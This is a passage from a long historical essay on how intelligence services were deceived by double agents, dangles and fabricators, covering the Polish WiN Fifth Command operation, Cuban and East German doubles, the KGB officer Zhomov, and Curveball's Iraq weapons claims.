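The offer also matched what Washington wanted. In June 1948, President Truman approved secret support for underground movements in communist countries. Grabowski writes in *Ostiary i nie tylko* that American and British planners hoped to strengthen existing partisan groups or create new ones. He names Gehlen, who had been among the firmest believers in Scherhorn, as one of the two men chosen to organise the work.

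The governments hired exiled airmen, many of them Polish, so that they could deny involvement. One of these pilots believed that the Soviets never protested about the flights because they were ashamed of how easily the aircraft got through. Where the secret police controlled the reception committee, they had a simpler reason not to interfere, since they wanted the parachutists to arrive.

Frydrych-Dominiak reports that the ministry collected 17 radio sets, more than a million dollars and several hundred kilograms of gold between the spring of 1948 and December 1952. It was in radio contact with the CIA and the British. It also received "Plan Volcano", a scheme for WiN to destroy Poland's transport junctions and main factories if a third world war broke out. The ministry could see from this plan what the Americans would want to attack.

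As Volcano shows, WiN's main task was to prepare for a future war, so its leaders could explain why it was doing very little. The Fifth Command therefore needed few staged events like those Giskes arranged at Kootwijk and MI5 at Hatfield.

### Loyal men who carried a false story

Some of the people who connected the Fifth Command with the West did not know it was fake. Adam Boryczka, a colonel in the real underground, helped maintain communication with the delegation. The police arrested him in 1954 and a court sentenced him to death. He was not executed, but left prison only in 1967.

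Stefan Skrzyszowski worked under a false name as a mechanic on a rescue boat in Elbląg. In May 1951 he met Wendrowski and Sieńko, who told him they belonged to WiN. Sieńko offered to get him to the West for training, and he took a radio operator's course at Langen in West Germany. In November 1952 an American military aircraft dropped him in north-western Poland. He gave Wendrowski the money and instructions he had brought, and the police arrested him.

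Skrzyszowski had come out of Poland, so the CIA could question him in person. He was brave, hostile to the government and honest about how he had joined, so he could have passed any test of loyalty. His interrogators could have learned more by asking which members he had met, who had made the introductions, and whether anyone outside that circle had ever seen those members do anything. His answers would have led back to Wendrowski and Sieńko, through whom he had met WiN.

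The operation ended on 27 December 1952. Polish newspapers printed statements in which "Kos" and "Wiktor", Sieńko's pseudonym, said they were giving themselves up and described their work for the Americans. By then about a hundred security officers were involved. Frydrych-Dominiak says Moscow ordered the operation closed to keep it from getting out of control, and Siewierski adds that its organisers feared the Americans would discover it.

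Police arrested about 230 people, and courts sentenced 15 of them to death and 55 to long prison terms. The Polish community abroad split over the revelation that exile parties had been working with the CIA, which became known as the Berg affair. The exiled president, August Zaleski, was among those who condemned the cooperation. The Polish security service was still teaching the case as a model in the 1980s.

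### What kind of visit could have worked

A visit is useful only if the envoy returns to his own people, where his handler can question him freely. If he doesn't return, the handler just has more messages to judge. Requiring envoys to return would have defeated the Scherhorn deception, at least as the NKVD ran it, because none of the men who found Scherhorn could have gone home without describing their arrest. It would not have been enough against the Fifth Command, which supplied its own travellers. In that case the CIA also needed to choose the envoy, keep his journey secret from WiN and the delegation, and get him in and out without relying on either.

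Sergeant R. showed that such a journey was possible even behind the Soviet front. He found the local population friendly and stayed free for three weeks. Skorzeny could have sent a similar team to villages along the route of the march instead of to Scherhorn's camp, where the NKVD was waiting. Two thousand soldiers with carts full of wounded would have left tracks and met many local people. If the team had found nobody who had seen them, that would have been strong evidence against the story. But the team might have got lost, or witnesses might have been afraid to talk, so Skorzeny would have needed several such reports before he abandoned the group.

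There was less to observe in Poland, since the underground was supposed to be hiding. The CIA could have picked someone from wartime records, whom Sieńko had not suggested, and asked for him to come to the West. The ministry might have found him and forced him to cooperate, but it would have had to act quickly, and he could have told the truth once he was safely out. The test would have been weaker if the ministry had threatened his family.

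Ridley says that the army group was never wholly convinced by Scherhorn but could not risk abandoning German troops. Like F Section with Phono, it could have kept sending supplies but no more people, at least until one wounded man had come back. The Germans asked for the right proof when they proposed the evacuation, but then made the mistake of accepting each reason for its failure and sending more men.

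The CIA also had a warning that it could have noticed without sending anyone to look. The police had destroyed four WiN leaderships in little more than two years, but the fifth survived for more than four years. It might have been luckier or more careful, but its survival was also a reason to ask whether the police were still trying to catch it.

One Polish partisan did become suspicious because of the visits he received. In 1951 the ministry was trying to reach the last armed groups in the north-east, an effort it later made part of Operation Cezary. According to Łabuszewski's *Kryptonim „Obszar”*, a medical student working for the police won the confidence of Kazimierz Krasowski, who led one of the groups, by offering to treat his sick child. The student then introduced a "Major Sten" from the supposed headquarters. Because the ministry had failed to coordinate its agents, another police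 agent reached Krasowski through a parish priest in early October, claiming to represent a different national organisation.

Krasowski knew how little remained of the underground in his district, and could see that it was attracting too many emissaries. The ministry withdrew the student and the major, but he still had doubts. The police did not catch him until September 1953, almost two years later.

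## Testing an agent's loyalty: Cuba, East Germany and a Moscow volunteer

The CIA believed in the Fifth Command largely because sincere people vouched for it. In Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union, the agency more often dealt with individual agents and had to work out whom each one was really serving. It could polygraph an agent, give him test tasks, ask him questions whose answers it already knew, and judge the value of what he delivered, but an opposing service that controlled him could prepare him for all four checks.

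### How a controlling service prepares its agent

The CIA decided to use the polygraph on agents in 1951, according to *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017). That year a new CIA chief in Seoul ordered tests for members of South Korean spy teams who had returned from North Korea. The examiners discovered that the Chinese had taken over the operation and killed or doubled many of the agents. After this success the agency tested far more of its agents. By 1972 almost a third of its polygraph posts were at overseas offices that helped to validate recruited spies, according to The History Reader's *The Evolution of CIA Polygraphy*.

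Training may help an agent pass a polygraph test, though handlers seldom hear about the cases in which it works. John Sullivan, a CIA examiner from 1968 to 1999, writes that in 1979 Czech intelligence was the only service that gave its agents such training. That year the CIA caught a trained Czech double who had been working with the FBI for four years. In *A Rejoinder on Polygraph*, a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, Sullivan says he caught a trained Czech double, probably the same man, in a test he ran for Ames.

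Two spies inside American intelligence also passed the polygraph. Ames passed twice while working for the Russians, and in a letter from prison he called the test junk science (Ames, 2000). Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, passed at least once, her lawyer told Johnson (2002, *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once*). Sullivan defends the polygraph but thinks it is much better at detecting lies than at confirming honesty.

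When a handler sets an agent a test task, the service controlling the agent can often let him carry it out. If the task is to collect a package from a park, the service's officers can let him collect it and film the person who left it. The task is a real test only if carrying it out would hurt the controlling service, and even then an agent in a police state has plenty of excuses for not doing it, such as a locked safe or a colleague who was watching.

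A correct answer to a test question may come from the captors, as it did when London asked about Noor Inayat Khan's family. The controlling service may not know which questions are tests, so its safest policy is to tell the truth about everything the handler might be able to check and lie only about the rest. A spy on the handler's own staff makes this much easier. Ames told the KGB which of its dangles the CIA had already recognised and, according to Orleans, later coached it on making better ones.

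The controlling service needs feed material to make an agent's reports look valuable, but it can choose items that do it little harm and that the handler badly wants.

### Cuba

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been a double agent. Some had been loyal to Fidel Castro from the beginning, and the Cubans had turned others later. In *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and a companion article, the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta quoted CIA sources as saying that Aspillaga had supplied enough names and dates to convince them. The sources also said that the double agents' invented reports had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

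Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst, puts the number of doubles at more than four dozen. *Castro's Secrets*, Coffey's (2012) review of Latell's book of the same name, describes how the Cuban intelligence service, the DGI, acquired them. The DGI recruited committed supporters of the revolution, some of them in their teens, and one defector said that 95% of its agents worked without pay. When the DGI learned that a CIA officer was interested in somebody in a third country, it tried to reach that person first. This resembled the "stake-out" that Begoum had described to CIA officers in 1962.

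Once Aspillaga had defected, the doubles were of little further use to Castro, and he put them on television. The series began on 6 July and included secretly shot film of American diplomats in the woods outside Havana, picking up bags and leaving electronic equipment. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* puts the number of false agents revealed in the series at 27. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference at which ten self-declared doubles showed reporters radios hidden in a picnic basket and toolboxes, and hollow artificial rocks in which they said the CIA had left money for them. One said that the CIA had awarded him a medal.

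The ten were poor witnesses in some respects. They gave different reasons for going public, and they accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever on no better evidence than their handlers' questions about public health. The film and the radios are harder to dismiss. Aspillaga told much the same story, even though he had betrayed the government that was now celebrating the ten.

In September 1987 a former American counterintelligence official warned the Miami Herald that Aspillaga might be misleading the CIA, and said he sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer. This was a sensible worry because a false defector could ruin genuine agents by calling them doubles. But it doesn't apply to the 27, because Cuba would hardly have presented genuine CIA spies as national heroes. For the other twenty or so, the public evidence that they were doubles is mainly Aspillaga's word and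 the CIA's acceptance of it.

Many agents in Moscow never left the country, but several of the ten Cubans said they had met CIA officers abroad, in countries including Spain, Panama, India and Japan, so the CIA could have polygraphed them. It did test Cuban agents, and almost none of them passed, according to Don Bohning's review of Sullivan's memoir *Gatekeeper*. The head of the CIA's Cuban operations group told the examiners that they must be "doing bad tests", because his agents couldn't all be bad. Sullivan replies that, with rare exceptions, the agents were all bad. ASIS International's *Gatekeeper* (2008) points out that an agent's failed test was a serious setback for the officer who ran him, so officers in the field had a reason to side with the group's chief.

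One service had supplied or turned nearly all of the agents, and once it understood how the CIA recruited, it could keep succeeding with the same method. The chief's objection would have been reasonable if each agent had instead decided for himself whether to betray the CIA.

Sullivan's story is weaker evidence for the polygraph than it appears. Bohning takes him to mean Cuban exiles, so the people in his story may not be the agents Aspillaga named. Also, an examiner who failed every Cuban would have been right about the Cuban agents whether or not the polygraph worked. Sullivan recalls a period in the 1980s when CIA examiners were told that everyone who came in was lying and that their job was to find out how much.

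It isn't clear how the Cuban doubles prepared for these tests. García Vázquez (2018), who has studied the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, reports that in March 1989 a lieutenant colonel in Cuba's interior ministry asked the Stasi how the CIA vetted agents and how to train doubles to pass the tests. This suggests that the Cubans had no reliable training of their own, and that their doubles had lasted so long because CIA officers disregarded the failures. But the CIA may also have tightened its tests after 1987, in which case the Cubans would have needed new advice.

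### East Germany and Fischer's charge

Stasi officers later claimed a more complete success. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s he knew that every CIA agent in East Germany had been a double from the start or had become one. He had identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and had sent doubles to him. Two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, wrote in 2009 that they had detected every operation the CIA carried out on East German territory.

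Wolf could count only the agents he knew about, so his total would have missed any CIA agent the Stasi never caught. Eichner and Dobbert also made a weaker claim than Wolf's, since the Stasi could detect an operation without controlling the agent. They admitted that the Stasi had never placed a spy inside the CIA, so nobody there could have given it a full list of agents.

American officials have confirmed the failure in general terms. The Washington Free Beacon quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, as saying that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the trouble had lasted more than twenty years. These admissions deserve considerable weight because they go against the agency's interest. They establish that the Stasi deceived the CIA on a large scale, but not that it controlled every agent.

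Long meetings with an agent are better than none, but a determined double can get through them undetected. The Stasi was not especially good at recognising doubles sent against it. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Braat and de Jong (2022) interviewed a man they call M., who worked against the Stasi from the 1960s, first for the Dutch security service and from 1981 for the CIA. He regularly travelled behind the Iron Curtain to meet his Stasi handlers, who could watch his behaviour on their own ground. He noticed a change in them only around 1988, and he suspects that Ames had betrayed him. The KGB had similar trouble with Morris Childs, an FBI double who made 52 trips behind the Iron Curtain and kept travelling even though the KGB interrogated him harshly several times.

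Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, brought the Cuban, East German and Soviet cases together in *Doubles Troubles* (2016). He counted nearly a hundred false recruits and called the result "a massive but largely ignored intelligence failure". He blamed careerism and the CIA's dependence on volunteers, which made it easy for an opponent to supply false ones.

The CIA argued in its defence that the doubles had provided some good intelligence even while under hostile control. This is very likely true, and it was true of MI5's doubles. But the controlling service chooses which true information to send, and readers who don't know the agent is controlled can't allow for that. The defence would be much stronger if the CIA had known at the time which agents were doubles. It did know or suspect that some of its later Soviet sources were controlled, and issued their reports anyway.

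Fischer overstates his case in places. He wrote that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA knew only what Wolf wanted it to know about East Germany, but agents were never its only source on the country. He also complained that the CIA learned from television that the Berlin Wall was opening. The East German leaders hadn't planned to open it that night, so even a loyal agent in their offices might not have known. Fischer also sued the agency in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case.

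Fischer's most doubtful claim concerns Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet electronics researcher who gave the CIA secrets of military radar until his arrest in 1985. Fischer (2015) called him a KGB creation, and the blog post *Well that was fast…* (2016) quotes passages of Fischer's 2016 article that repeat the argument. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on the CIA's operational files and treats Tolkachev as genuine. Those files can't settle the matter alone, since a good double would look genuine in them too. But the CIA believed that his material had saved the Pentagon billions of dollars, and Soviet officers of the period were afraid to release even worthless documents. The claim that the KGB did so much damage to its own military for a deception would need strong evidence.

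### The volunteer on the Red Arrow

By 1987 the CIA badly wanted to know why it had lost so many Soviet sources over the previous two years. Ames had betrayed them. To protect him, the KGB tried to persuade the CIA that KGB surveillance teams in Moscow had caught the spies through skill and the Americans' carelessness. It assigned Aleksandr Zhomov, a 32-year-old officer in its domestic counterintelligence branch who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers, to deliver this explanation. The CIA's file on him is still secret, and Orleans reconstructed the case from published accounts, many by people who took part.

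In May 1987 Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's chief in Moscow, on the Red Arrow, the overnight train to Leningrad. Zhomov gave him a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In the note he described his own job accurately but did not give his real name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to go to America. The CIA gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

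The note also set out how they would keep in touch. On Friday nights Downing was to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave his car unlocked with a briefcase inside. Zhomov would search the briefcase, as a KGB officer might, and leave documents in it. If Downing had a message, he was to leave it in the briefcase in a marked envelope. Downing followed the plan every Friday, but Zhomov came only about once a month, and Downing never knew which week.

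The plan prevented the CIA from questioning him properly. If Downing had asked for a long meeting, Zhomov could have replied, as a genuine volunteer in his position could have, that his own surveillance men would notice his absence.

In June Zhomov warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to keep the Moscow station busy. They began to appear in July and matched his descriptions. This showed that he had access to KGB plans, but not that he was loyal, because the KGB was sending the volunteers and could make his warning come true. The station accepted them, since turning them away might have made the KGB suspect a leak and put Zhomov in danger. The volunteers soon took up most of the station's time.

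He also gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of its sources whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, including what had happened to each. The CIA could compare the names with its own losses but could not check his explanation that surveillance had caught them. That explanation was false, and the KGB ran the operation to make the CIA believe it. The KGB lost little by giving up the list, because these spies were already dead or in prison.

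### The belief that the KGB never dangled its own officers

Zhomov's rank also counted in his favour. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, studied Soviet volunteers whom the agency's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, had dismissed as provocations. Gerber concluded that most had probably been genuine. He also found no case in which the KGB had dangled one of its staff officers, presumably because the officer might really defect. The CIA's Soviet division turned this finding into a rule of thumb that the KGB did not dangle staff officers, and people in the FBI believed the same.

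Nothing in the public record suggests that Gerber thought the KGB could never change its practice. Ames had worked in the division and had probably told the KGB about the rule. If so, the KGB could choose a staff officer because the CIA would find him convincing.

By 1987 Gerber was head of the division. Despite his old finding, he and his deputy, Paul Redmond, were suspicious of Zhomov from the start. They decided to run him because a genuine volunteer would be valuable, and a dangle's reports would at least show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. That was a reasonable way to begin, provided they found out which he was before the case did too much damage.

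After the first deliveries, Zhomov never again supplied anything certain to hurt the KGB. Counterintelligence officers wanted to send him sharper questions, but some of the division's leaders resisted because they feared this would "make him mad". He gave vague or improbable answers to the questions he did receive. When a question was very difficult, he said he was saving his most sensitive information until the CIA had got him safely out of the country.

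In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former colleague of GTPROLOGUE, defected to the FBI. He recognised GTPROLOGUE's photograph, and the CIA finally learned that the man's name was Zhomov. Papushin knew nothing about a deception, but he said that Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter.

By April 1990 five people at headquarters had access to the case. After each exchange of messages they held a straw poll on whether Zhomov was genuine. In about half of these polls, a majority said he was. They still had not settled the question after almost three years of correspondence.

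### Offering him a way out

The division then tested Zhomov by offering to smuggle him out. If he was genuine, he would get what he had asked for. If he was a dangle, the KGB would have to either let one of its own counterintelligence officers go to the West, where the CIA could question him for as long as it liked, or find a reason for him to stay.

Zhomov agreed to go and supplied photographs for an altered American passport, which the CIA left for him in a hiding place in Moscow. He was to travel to Estonia on 10 July 1990 and take the ferry to Helsinki. He had not arrived by 14 July. That night Mike Cline, Downing's successor, took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad with his wife, and a man who may have been Zhomov slipped her an angry note. The writer complained that the false identity was too dangerous to use and said he would lie low and make contact when he felt safe. In Leningrad the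 Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the watchers.

The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled Zhomov all along. No single event would have proved it. Real defectors lose their nerve, a badly made passport can frighten anyone, and following CIA officers was his job. But he had now refused the one thing he had said he wanted, after years of using it as his reason for not answering questions.

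The test gave the KGB a CIA passport and revealed an escape route, which the agency could then no longer use safely. The KGB had also taken money from the CIA. The Washington Free Beacon repeats an estimate of $1 million, which Orleans considers unproven. The case did more harm to Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer. In 1989 the CIA apparently discarded his information partly because of what Zhomov had told it about dangles.

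Zhomov may even have helped the KGB test Ames. Ames, who did not know that GTPROLOGUE was a dangle, warned the KGB about him during 1990. The KGB already knew every detail of the operation, so it could check Ames's reports against the facts to see whether he still had access and was still telling it everything. Most tests of this kind require the handler to ask a question with a known answer, but here the KGB did not have to ask.

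No evidence shows that the CIA ever accepted Zhomov's explanation for its losses. He may have gained the KGB some time. CIA investigators began to look at Ames, as one of several suspects, only in November 1989, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

### Warning signs that genuine agents also show

Some of the signs that Orleans thinks should have worried the CIA earlier are easier to explain away than others.

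| Warning sign | Could a genuine agent show it? |
|---|---|
| He decided when and how all contact took place | Yes. In Moscow a careless meeting could cost him his life |
| He had exactly the access the CIA most wanted | Yes. Any very valuable volunteer looks too good to be true |
| He said he rarely saw information that his job should have given him | Sometimes. Offices do keep secrets from their own staff, but the excuse wears thin over three years |
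| He answered test questions vaguely and held back his best material | Sometimes. He might want a guarantee that the CIA would rescue him |
| A colleague contradicted his account of his marriage | Sometimes. Colleagues can be wrong about a marriage |
| The KGB clumsily exposed two of the false volunteers and did nothing to repair the damage | Yes. But this fitted badly with his story of a brilliant KGB |
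| He wanted to leave but never asked when | Rarely |

The last sign, that Zhomov never asked for an escape date, is most informative when combined with his reason for holding back. A man saving his secrets until he is safe has every reason to ask. The CIA could have offered him the passport as soon as he began using this excuse. The offer would have exposed the same escape route, but the Moscow station might have stopped working for him much sooner.

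## Checking what a source could know: fabricators and Curveball

The CIA learned Zhomov's real name because one of his KGB colleagues defected. A fabricator works for no opposing service, so no defector can expose him this way.

In some ways a fabricator should be easier to catch than a double agent. MI5 could stage an explosion to support Chapman, and the KGB could send out the false volunteers that Zhomov had predicted. A fabricator has only his memory, whatever he can read, and the hints he picks up from the questions he is asked. If he says he worked in a certain building in a certain year, he can't alter the building or the payroll to match his story. Garbo was a fabricator when he wrote about Britain from Lisbon, and anyone who knew Glasgow could have caught him.

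A handler who suspects fabrication therefore looks for claims that he can compare with something outside the source's reach. The usual questions are:

- Access: did he have the job he describes, and would it have shown him what he reports?
- Dates and places: was he in the country at the time, and does the site look the way he says?
- Sub-sources: if other people told him, who are they, and can the handler meet any of them?
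- Repeated interviews: does the story stay the same when somebody goes back over it, or does it improve as he learns what interests his questioners?
- Motive: what is he getting for his reports, and does he keep reporting once he has it?
- Originality: has he ever been right about something that he couldn't have read and that his listeners didn't already believe?

Honest sources fail some of these checks too. Refugees mix up dates, want visas, and have good reasons not to name friends still at home.

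### Ostro and the paper mills

Paul Fidrmuc, code-named Ostro, was a freelance agent who sent the Abwehr reports from Lisbon. The National Archives' catalogue entry for one of his British files, *Paul Georg FIDRMUC, alias FIDERMUTZ, RANTZAU, codename OSTRO*, describes his reports as prolific, mostly inaccurate, and based on gossip, speculation and the press. The Abwehr had agreed never to ask him to name his agents, so it gave up the check most likely to expose him. MI5 found no sign that he had any agents.

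The British followed the reports of Fidrmuc, codenamed Ostro, in decrypted Abwehr messages and mostly saw nothing to worry about. Shortly before D-Day, though, he came close enough to the truth that they considered killing him. Anyone who guesses often enough about an invasion will sometimes be right, so a German officer would have needed Ostro's whole record, including the misses, to tell a lucky guess from a secret. MI5 did not control Ostro, so his reports were independent of the double agents' reports, but he knew too little for the Germans to use them as a check. When an MI5 interrogator complimented him in January 1947 on mixing truth and invention well enough to fool his own headquarters, Fidrmuc pretended to be embarrassed.

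After the war, American officers used the term "paper mills" for émigrés who sold invented or padded reports. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024) uses the Association of Hungarian Veterans as its example. American services struggled to get behind the Iron Curtain, and the association, like other émigré groups, seemed to offer a way in. But it lost most of its good sources, and communist security services penetrated it. A handler who has established that his source is a fabricator therefore can't rule out that an opposing service will use him. By the mid-1950s the Americans had cut off these groups and taken over their remaining good sources.

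A mill could also sell to several agencies at once, and agencies that didn't know they shared a source might take each other's reports as confirmation. The American remedy was a central register of sources, described in the papers in the CIA's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957). A 1952 form had spaces for how and from whom a source got his information, his probable motive, and his pay per report or per month. Under the 1957 procedures, each agency submitted its sources' dates and places of birth, and the CIA checked them for matches with known fabricators. If a fabricator seemed likely to keep selling, the CIA would send a "burn" report denouncing him to American agencies and, where necessary, to friendly foreign services.

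A burned source can get around this by reporting through somebody else. *Émigré intelligence reporting* (Stout, 2007) describes "Ali", an Iranian exile in Paris who offered the CIA intelligence through an American congressman. In June 2004 Ali wrote that with financial help he could give the exact locations of coming terrorist attacks. He would not name his sub-sources, and a former CIA chief in Paris said that none of his predictions had come true. Ali later told a magazine that much of his information came from Manucher Ghorbanifar, a figure from the Iran-Contra affair whom the CIA had already burned. He said Ghorbanifar had used him because Ghorbanifar had "problems in Washington". Stout still thinks nobody can know for sure whether Ali was a charlatan.

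A burn report also leaves the fabricator's earlier reports in the files. A 1953 draft in the CIA papers would have required agencies to attach to each notice a list of every report based on the source's information, with serial numbers and dates. The agencies did not approve the draft, and the 1957 procedures did not include this requirement.

### How Curveball's story reached Washington

In November 1999 a Baghdad-born chemical engineer in his late twenties landed in Munich on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a 2005 investigation based on interviews with about 30 officials and other experts, reports that he told immigration officials he had embezzled government money and faced prison in Iraq. The Germans sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where he joined a long queue of Iraqis. There he told the BND, Germany's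 foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team that equipped trucks to produce biological weapons.

Many Iraqis in his position offered stories. A former official of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had helped question about 50 of them in Germany and thought most of what they said was "garbage". The BND took this Iraqi more seriously. It assigned him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball.

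Curveball said that Iraq's Military Industrial Commission had hired him out of university in 1994. He also said he had helped assemble a germ factory on trucks in 1997 at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses southeast of Baghdad. He gave dimensions and temperature ranges for the equipment, named more than a dozen colleagues, and helped the Germans build a scale model that showed trucks entering and leaving at either end of a building. But he couldn't say which microbes the trucks were meant to produce, and he knew about the other sites only second-hand.

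The BND refused to let the Americans meet Curveball, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. He usually spoke to the BND in Arabic through an interpreter, with some English and later some German mixed in. The BND wrote summaries in German, and a DIA team in Munich translated them into English and summarised them again. DIA headquarters passed these summaries to the CIA's weapons analysts, and CIA artists turned his crude sketches into detailed drawings.

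Robin Butler, who headed the British inquiry into the failure, told the Los Angeles Times that incomplete BND reports had misled the British about what the trucks could make. The British assumed the trucks could make weapons-grade material such as anthrax spores, but Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

The DIA circulated almost 100 of Curveball's reports without trying to establish whether he was telling the truth. Its officials later told a presidential commission that they had been only a "conduit". In their view, if analysts found the information credible, the source was validated. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but they can't tell from a translated summary whether the source ever had the job he claimed.

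The commission did not accept the lack of access as an excuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. CIA operations officers routinely tried to assess sources whom only a foreign service could meet. The DIA could have asked the BND for Curveball's first asylum statement, which had nothing to do with germ weapons, or looked for former colleagues who had also left Iraq. In January 2003, the CIA asked for transcripts of his interviews and gave the Germans three days to produce them.

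### The one American who met him

In May 2000 the BND allowed a doctor working for the CIA to see Curveball and take a blood sample. The CIA understood that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 technicians. Antibodies could show whether he had been exposed to anthrax or another germ, and he had no way to fake them. The test was well chosen, but the result was inconclusive.

The BND introduced the doctor as a German. He kept quiet because his German was poor, and was surprised to hear Curveball speak excellent English. He also noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover. The hangover was weak evidence about his reports, but his English mattered more, because it showed that one of the BND's reasons for refusing the Americans access to him was untrue. They had to rely on the BND for everything else they knew about him.

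BND officers told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that Curveball had only passed on rumours of the accident and had never claimed to be there. But the BND had allowed a blood test that made sense only if he might have been exposed, which suggests that it took the possibility seriously in 2000.

### What the analysts took for confirmation

By early 2001 the BND was complaining that Curveball was "out of control" and that it couldn't find him. After he received asylum that year, he largely stopped cooperating. The CIA officer responsible for operations in Germany later observed that Curveball's reports had improved markedly over time and then declined once he had the equivalent of a green card. A fabricator who wanted a visa would behave like this, but so might a frightened refugee who had said all he knew.

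Satellite pictures provided a better check. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall at Djerf al Nadaf stood across the path Curveball's trucks were supposed to take. CIA analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive American satellites. The idea was not absurd, since Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, but the analysts could use it to explain away any missing evidence. When pictures of another site showed no mobile plant, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the plants were "well hidden".

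They were just as generous in judging how Curveball told his story. His technical detail impressed them. According to the Los Angeles Times, his failure to supply more of it also impressed them, since a liar might have claimed to know everything.

In April 2002 MI6 told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator. The analysts still trusted him. American contractors had confirmed that his design would work, inspectors had found Iraqi documents that discussed "mobile fermentation", and pictures showed some of the buildings he described. All of this would also have been true if he were just a chemical engineer who knew Baghdad and had heard some gossip. His story also matched what his listeners already suspected. UN inspectors had been speculating about mobile germ factories since 1992, and in 1994 they had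 stopped suspicious trucks in Baghdad that turned out to contain ice cream.

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for the president and Congress. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, having said in earlier estimates only that it could have them. They attributed the finding on mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as a defector they considered credible. The drafters apparently used "credible" to mean that his reports were technically plausible, but a reader who didn't know this would have thought that somebody had checked the man himself.

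The mistake also affected judgments about chemical weapons, a subject on which Curveball claimed no special knowledge. One analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was based on the confidence about biological weapons.

### A known fabricator as a second witness

The "multiple sources" were Curveball, who supplied about 100 reports, and three others who supplied one each. One of the three was a former major in Iraqi intelligence. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had brought him to the DIA. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors.

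The DIA first questioned the major in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it in the database. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and recognise the report as the major's, which was not always obvious from the text. By July the agencies were using the report again. They cited it in the October estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The list of reports for every notice in the 1953 draft was meant to address this problem.

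A DIA official who knew about the notice attended both of the final meetings on Powell's speech, on 2 and 3 February, but said afterwards that he hadn't realised the information came from the major. His agency had not traced the draft's claims to their sources before sending him.

Another of the three, an asylum seeker, had reported mobile plants in June 2001. He retracted the claim in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled or corrected his report.

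The BND heard about these other witnesses from the Americans. "They kept on telling us there were three or four sources," a senior German intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times. The Germans assumed that Washington had strong evidence of its own. In December 2002 they again refused to let the CIA meet Curveball but agreed to public use of his information. The CIA's leaders took this as a sign that the BND trusted him. Each service's confidence reassured the other, though neither had checked his story against records or people in Iraq.

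### Who warned whom

In early autumn 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, invited a BND officer in Washington to lunch and asked for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the officer said that Curveball had suffered a breakdown, was "crazy" and was probably a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this if anyone asked officially. The officer has declined to discuss the conversation. Drumheller told colleagues about it but thought it "no big deal" at the time, because he assumed the CIA had other sources.

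On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. The head of Drumheller's group for Germany argued that nobody had vetted him and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. She said the confirmed details showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst defended him just as strongly. In one such argument, according to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the group chief replied angrily, "That's where he got it too." McLaughlin's assistant thought the analyst knew the case best and wrote a summary that played down the doubts.

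Accounts of what happened next conflict. Drumheller said that shortly before Powell's speech he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also said that he raised the subject with George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone the night before the speech, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet agreed that he had called Drumheller but denied that they discussed Curveball.

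McLaughlin said that he did not remember the conversation and that no such meeting appeared on his calendar. In a public reply on 1 April 2005, he asked why nobody had turned the BND officer's warning into a formal notice and withdrawn the reports. He said that nobody had come forward when the agencies drafted the October estimate or in the weeks after Powell spoke, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if someone had made the doubts clear to him.

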